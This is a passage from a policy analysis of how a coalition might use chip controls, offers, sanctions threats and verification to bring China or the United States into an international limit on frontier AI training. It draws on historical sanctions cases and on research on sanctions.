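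Iran and North Korea may have wanted the bomb partly to protect themselves from attack, so each threat strengthened their reason to build it. By contrast, a state with a secure nuclear arsenal does not need superintelligence for that purpose, unless it fears that a rival's superintelligence would make the arsenal useless. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* treats whether China expects this as an open question.

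The United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, as Hendrycks and colleagues mention, but did not attack. China tested its first bomb in 1964 and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992 with its arsenal intact. In 1969, during a border conflict, the Soviet Union hinted that it might strike China's nuclear sites. China returned to border talks that autumn but kept its weapons. A threat of force may therefore get a large state to negotiate without persuading it to give up what it considers essential.

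Threats of sabotage or force look more useful for keeping an agreement than for obtaining one. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that wary rivals would not accept a halt without some way to detect and stop cheating. Two governments that want a limit might be reassured to know that each could disable a secret project in the other's country.

### What control of chips changes

Sabotage has a more lasting effect if the target cannot replace its hardware. Suppose an attack destroyed 200,000 H100-equivalents, about a tenth of China's stock. At Epoch AI's estimated 2026 production rates, Nvidia could replace them in about three days and Huawei in about twelve weeks. Huawei would need more than ten months if it had only Chinese-made memory. The same attack would therefore set China back much further than the United States, where rebuilding the data centre would take longer than making the chips.

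Chip control also reduces the need for force. Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years, which would slow a project's growth without an attack. Force would be most useful against chips that the outsider already had. Even then, it would enforce a high limit on training better than a low one, because the largest training runs need huge, conspicuous data centres. A run at MIRI's low limit needs so few chips that no government could find and disable every suitable cluster in China or the United States.

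Records of where chips are would make large projects easier to find, but they could also serve as a list of targets. Asharq Al-Awsat reports that Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, has said inspectors probably want to see the bombed sites to assess how well American weapons worked. A government that feared attack would have similar reasons to hide its chips or spread them out. MIRI's draft would do little to reassure it, because the United States and China, the members most able to attack, would receive all the monitoring data.

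## Which combinations worked, and how chip control changes them

The table lists the historical cases and the chip dispute in rough order of date.

| Case and outsider | Why it held back | Incentive | Pressure | Leadership | Counter-leverage | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone treaty: China and India, 1987–92 | Cost; wanted money and technology | Fund and ten-year delay | Trade ban on non-members | Early American and European cuts | Future CFC production | Both joined |
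| Missile exports: China, 1991–2004 | Sales revenue; influence in South Asia | Satellites and computers | Halts to American exports | Members limited their own exports | More missile sales | Kept its promises only in part; never gained admission |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty: China, 1992 | Saw it as discriminatory | Could keep its arsenal | Isolation after 1989 | US–Soviet arms reductions | Little | Joined |
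| Plutonium: North Korea, 1994 | Wanted the option of a bomb | Fuel oil and two reactors | Risk of American bombing | None | Could shell Seoul | Froze production until 2002 |
| Test ban: China, 1996 | Wanted to finish its tests | Say over inspection rules | Fear of isolation | Other powers stopped first | Could refuse to sign | Stopped testing and signed, but has not ratified |
| Nuclear trade with Iran: China, 1997 | Export business | American reactors | Brief halt to export financing | None | Lost sales for American firms | Promised no new cooperation and mostly complied |
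| Aviation charge: China, the United States and others, 2012 | Objected to a foreign charge | Free allowances; possible exemption | Fines; loss of landing rights | EU charged its own flights | Airbus orders | EU suspended the charge |
| Nuclear programme: Iran, 2015–26 | Wanted to keep enriching uranium | Sanctions relief in 2015 | Sanctions, later bombing | None | Shipping through Hormuz | Accepted limits, then broke them after the United States left |
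| Chip controls: China, 2022–26 | No limit on offer | None for restraint | Denial of chips and tools | None by the US government | Rare earths | Less compute, but no limit |
| Carbon border charge: Turkey, 2025 | Cost to industry | Deduction for its own carbon price | Charge on its exports | EU's own carbon price | Little | Passed a climate law |
| Shipping charge: United States, 2025–26 | Objected to a foreign tax | None | Charge on ships that carry its trade | Regional charges | Tariffs, port fees, visa limits | Members delayed and weakened the charge |

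### Pressure with and without an offer

In five of these cases, a state under pressure accepted a limit in return for a benefit it could earn by its own conduct: the ozone treaty, North Korea's freeze, China's nuclear trade with Iran, the 2015 Iran deal and Turkey's climate law. The aviation charge, the shipping charge and the chip controls applied pressure without such an offer, and no large outsider accepted a comparable limit. The EU did offer exemptions from the aviation charge, but only at its own discretion. Iran is the most useful comparison because it accepted limits in return for sanctions relief and resisted inspection once the offer was gone.

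So pressure does seem to have worked mainly alongside an attainable offer. But four episodes fit this badly.

China gave up the most under the test ban, even though other governments offered and threatened the least in that case. It also joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without a specific payment. In both cases, refusing would have left China conspicuously alone. A training limit with only a handful of members would not create that pressure.

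China was rewarded three times for its promises on missile sales, and reportedly kept selling. The United States had released the satellites and computers at once, so it had little left to withhold without starting a new dispute.

American officials also won the shipping vote of October 2025 largely by making threats and offering nothing in return. But they were threatening small flag states and asking only for a vote to delay, so the same method is unlikely to make China or the United States give up frontier training.

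The cases also differ in whether the pressure helped members' own firms, as the ozone treaty's trade ban did, or cost them sales, as the chip controls do. Only the test ban required a great power to give up something central to its own military strength. Eleven cases, chosen because they resemble the AI problem, cannot establish a general rule, so the pattern is worth checking against much larger collections of sanctions.

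### What research on sanctions adds

The best-known collection comes from the economist Gary Hufbauer and co-authors. Hufbauer, in *Sanctions Sometimes Succeed*, reports success in about a third of 224 episodes since 1914. An episode counts if the sender got at least part of what it wanted and sanctions contributed substantially. Success was rarer for ambitious goals, such as weakening a country's military. From 1970 to 2014 senders achieved these in 15 of 53 episodes, or 28 percent. (Hufbauer's text gives 22 percent, which does not match its own table.)

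*Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (Pape 1997) re-examined the 40 successes among the 115 cases in an earlier version of the collection and accepted only five. Of the other 35, Pape found that 18 had ended through direct or indirect use of force, eight had no evidence that the target had conceded, six were not really economic sanctions, and three were unclear. Kimberly Ann Elliott, one of Hufbauer's co-authors, replied that their study had asked whether sanctions contributed to an outcome, not whether they caused it alone. *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work* (Pape 1998) defended Pape's count of five.

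Pape's objection matters a great deal to a government that hopes sanctions can replace force, but Elliott's question is more useful to a coalition that plans to combine several measures. Sabatini and Isard (2025) likewise conclude in a Chatham House paper that sanctions work best as part of a broader strategy.

Newer collections give broadly similar rates. *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) covers 1,412 cases, including threats that nobody carried out. Among cases with a known outcome, the target gave in at least partly in 37.5 percent, or 56 percent if negotiated settlements count. Nearly half of the 1,412 cases were trade disputes, so the rates for a training limit would probably be lower. CNAS's *Five Key Conditions Associated with Successful Sanctions Outcomes* (2019) gives a success rate of about 40 percent for conventional trade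 and financial sanctions, but only about 20 percent for most targeted sanctions, including those that, like chip controls, aim at a single sector.

Whether sanctions work depends heavily on relations between the two governments. In Hufbauer's data, sanctions succeeded against 46 percent of targets that had been on cordial terms with the sender and 18 percent of antagonistic ones. *The Sanctions Paradox* (Drezner 1999) explains that a government expecting more disputes with the sender worries that giving way now will weaken it in the next one, through both the material loss and a reputation for yielding. A friendly government has less reason to worry about that and can concentrate on the immediate cost. Drezner therefore predicts that an adversary will make moderate concessions if sanctions hurt it far more than they hurt the sender, and only minor ones if the two sides' costs are close. Allies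 concede more, but a government will seldom try to coerce an ally unless the costs are very uneven.

China might refuse a limit that seemed otherwise acceptable, partly because stopping its largest training runs would leave it with less to bargain with in later disputes over Taiwan or trade. Equal duties and a right to withdraw would reduce that loss.

Threats can also work better than the sanctions themselves. Sanctions hurt both sides, so a target that would rather concede than suffer them has reason to concede before they start. Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, tested this on 195 American disputes over trade, labour standards and the environment. The United States won significant concessions in 67 percent of the disputes that ended with a threat and 42 percent of those where it imposed sanctions. The difference is smaller in Morgan and colleagues' data. If settlements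 count as successes and unknown outcomes as failures, the success rate is 46 percent for threats alone and 37 percent for imposed sanctions.

Pape thinks trade disputes are poor evidence about more ambitious political goals, and nobody has comparable records of secret threats over security. Still, Drezner's reasoning exposes a gap in the evidence on chips. The United States imposed its controls without first asking China to limit training, so China's refusal to change course since 2022 is weak evidence of how it would respond to a threat it could avoid by accepting a limit.

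The target must also believe that conceding will end the punishment. Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, argues that strong states prevail only about a third of the time because their targets expect to be punished whether or not they concede. Making a threat more credible can make the promise of relief less credible. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* finds that a coercing state's power can also weaken that promise, so a powerful state needs a reputation for restraint. Leadership therefore has a second use, because a government that has kept its own limits is easier to believe when it promises to lift the limits on another state.

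Severe sanctions do not make up for the lack of such a promise. Drezner's *How not to sanction* examines the United Nations sanctions on Iraq between the two Gulf wars and the American sanctions on Iran from 2018. Both imposed crippling costs without any observable concessions.

These figures come mostly from large senders sanctioning much smaller targets, so they may well overstate what anyone could extract from China or the United States. Sanctions also appear to be slow. Hufbauer's successful episodes lasted 4.4 years on average, while a follower in Gan's model takes about one year to overtake a leader that has stopped.

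### Four positions in the chip supply chain

Most sanctions work only if they hurt a government enough to change its mind. Pape separates these from a strategic embargo, which denies an adversary specific goods to delay its military progress. Denying chips to an outsider can both put pressure on its government and delay the training that the coalition wants to limit, because that training requires chips. The success rates above are based only on concessions, so they don't measure delay. The length of the delay depends on how many chips the outsider already has and can make.

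Denial is strongest when the coalition holds every chokepoint and the outsider has few chips. Suppose a state owns 10,000 H100s and uses them at 40 percent of peak speed. A training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take it eight years. It would also value an offer of chips highly, and inspectors would have few sites to visit. The members could limit their own training first, since this state could not quickly overtake them. Threatening force would help little and make the situation more dangerous.

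Even this position weakens within a few years. If the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, as MIRI's draft assumes, then after three years the state could reach the capability of that eight-year run in about 108 days. It could also rent chips abroad. Enforcing a low ceiling would require inspections from the start, because the same 10,000 chips could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in three days.

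Once the outsider makes some of its own chips, controls on memory and chipmaking tools matter more than controls on finished chips. At the production rate Epoch AI estimates for 2026, Huawei would need about 2.3 years to add two million H100-equivalents, roughly China's present stock. With only Chinese-made memory, it would need almost nine years. Both figures assume that production doesn't grow and no chips wear out. An offer of better memory or tools could keep its value longer than an offer of finished chips, but it would be much harder to take back.

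The Soviet Union offers some precedent for how quickly a country adapts to export controls. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, an American official estimated in 1978 that the Western embargo had contributed to a lead of two to five years over the Soviets in electronics. The CIA soon found that the Soviets were catching up faster than expected in military uses of integrated circuits. The article argues that Soviet industry was bad at absorbing the technology it obtained, whereas Chinese firms are good at it. Expecting controls on China to produce a lead of a few years may therefore be optimistic, except for machines as hard to copy as ASML's.

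If the outsider holds a chokepoint, threats by individual members become less effective because it can single them out for retaliation. Mutual relief, in which each side lifts a control when the other does, becomes more useful, as do stockpiles and a fund to compensate members that suffer retaliation. China's hold on rare earths would probably weaken sooner than American control of chip designs, chipmaking tools and light sources for ASML's machines.

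A large installed stock weakens denial most of all, because the outsider can go on training with what it has. If a fraction $w$ of its chips wears out each year and it replaces none, a stock of $S_0$ takes

$$t = \frac{\ln(S_0/S_1)}{-\ln(1-w)}\ \text{years}$$

to shrink to $S_1$. With an invented value of one fifth for $w$, the roughly 14 million H100-equivalents in the United States would take 8.7 years to shrink to the two million that China has. With one third, they would take 4.8 years. Verification and restraint that the outsider can see become more important here, as do threats to investors or market access.

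Some countries hold more than one of these positions. China makes some chips, refines rare earths, and has a chip stock that is much smaller than America's but large enough to reach a low ceiling on training. The United States has the largest stock and controls several chokepoints, but it still depends on Taiwan and South Korea for new chips.

### A sequence for China outside a US-led agreement

The sequence below is an inference from the cases and estimates above. No government has proposed it in this exact form, and its quantities and periods are illustrative.

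The United States could begin with a six-month legal cap on its own largest training runs, with records that Chinese inspectors could check. Six months is well short of the year a follower needs in Gan's model. The United States and its allies should stockpile rare earths and equipment for inspecting data centres beforehand, because both take time to prepare.

In the first weeks, the coalition would publish its offer. It might promise China four million H100-equivalents over four years, or 250,000 each quarter, in return for accepting a common limit. The quarterly deliveries would slightly exceed Huawei's expected quarterly output in 2026, but a year's deliveries would take only about 4 percent of Nvidia's annual output. If China broke the limit after one year, it would lose the three million H100-equivalents not yet delivered. Chips would go only to sites open to inspectors. Since Beijing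 distrusts American supply, the coalition should also offer to remove some Chinese companies from American blacklists.

The coalition would next make a threat with a deadline. Most chip controls are already in force, so it needs a measure it has not yet used, such as ending foreign servicing of Chinese chipmaking machines. The bills before Congress in December 2026 could use up part of this leverage. Congress could instead pass controls that take effect on a fixed date unless China accepts the ceiling, and that lapse when inspectors confirm compliance. The threat and the assurance would then be in the same law, and a president could not easily trade either away for magnets.

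Verification would start before the first large delivery, with both sides declaring their chips and allowing visits to their largest data centres. China should gain full membership, with an equal say in changing the rules, once it meets published conditions. Letting any member block its admission would repeat the missile regime's mistake.

Sabatini and Isard recommend that governments measure whether sanctions achieve their aims and what unintended effects they have. The table lists suggested indicators to watch at each step.

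| Move | What could make it fail | What would show it failing |
|---|---|---|
| American restraint | A president reverses it, or Chinese developers catch up too fast | New Chinese models arrive less than three months behind American ones |
| Offer of chips | Beijing still fears dependence, or a training limit removes its main use for them | Permitted chips pile up in Hong Kong again |
| Dated threat | Dutch and Japanese firms win exemptions, or China cuts off rare earths | Servicing continues after the deadline; China issues fewer mineral licences |
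| Verification | Either side hides chips or shuts inspectors out | China declares far fewer than two million H100-equivalents; visits take weeks to arrange |
| Admission | A member blocks China or adds conditions | China meets the published terms but gets no date for entry |

The offer looks like the weakest step, since Beijing would rather support Huawei and may need foreign chips less from around 2030. The plan has a better chance if Beijing also fears what American developers are building, because the cap itself would then be part of what Beijing gains.

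### A sequence for the United States outside an agreement of others

In Drezner's model, allies seldom coerce a state when doing so would hurt them about as much as the target, and Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would also risk their defence by coercing the United States. This model fits the situation better than Hufbauer's averages, which come mostly from targets much smaller than the sender. Those averages might suggest that the United States is the easier target, because sanctions succeeded against 47 percent of democracies and 27 percent of autocracies, and most of the chip states are American allies. Morgan and colleagues also found that other countries threatened or sanctioned the United States more often than any other target, in 103 cases from 1945 to 2005.

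Members would therefore need to insure one another before making any public demand. They could stockpile chips and promise compensation from a shared fund to any member the United States punished, though no fund could replace American protection.

Ideally, China would make the next move. It could stop training above the proposed ceiling for six months and admit inspectors, including Americans. Because China is already behind, it would lose less by pausing than a leader would, though it would still fall further back. American leaders have repeatedly defended racing by saying that China would otherwise pull ahead. A Chinese pause that Americans could check would weaken that argument, or show that it was not their main reason for racing.

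The offer to Washington would include a secure supply of memory, packaging and rare earths, and an equal say in the rules. The ceiling would apply only to training, so American companies could keep using their much larger stock of chips to serve customers. The offer may still be worth less to them than the chance of winning the AI race.

Members could then announce that deliveries of new processors and memory would fall from a certain date. Hufbauer advises imposing sanctions at full strength from the start, because gradual pressure gives the target time to rally support. The middle-power plan instead raises its penalties in stages, which its members could more easily afford. A large cut with several months' notice might be the best compromise, since investors would react to the announcement while members still had time to bargain.

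Shipping records from Taiwan and South Korea would give members a good estimate of new American compute even without American help, but they would not show how the chips were used. Inspectors would need access to American data centres to find that out, and the United States would want the same access in China.

| Move | What could make it fail | What would show it failing |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual insurance | Members doubt that others will pay, or fear losing American protection | Governments seek private exemptions from Washington |
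| Chinese restraint | China trains in secret, or Washington ignores the pause | Inspectors find undeclared clusters; American officials give new reasons to race |
| Offer of supply | American companies expect to gain more by winning | Washington refuses even to discuss a ceiling |
| Dated threat | The United States withholds tools, parts or defence | One chip state postpones its cut; American technology shares recover |
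| Verification and admission | Companies resist inspectors, or the Senate rejects a treaty | Inspectors have no legal right of entry; fewer than two-thirds of senators support it |

An executive agreement would avoid the Senate vote, but a later president could withdraw from it, as Trump withdrew from the Iran deal in 2018. Because of that risk, other members might keep part of their chip supply in reserve until Congress wrote the limit into law.

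This sequence looks much less promising than the one for China because the coalition's members would have to risk more and the United States could keep training for years on the chips it already has. A partial version could still be useful if American opinion was already turning toward limits. China's pause and a joint offer of supply would give an American government something to accept, without obliging the allies to carry out a threat that would badly hurt them.
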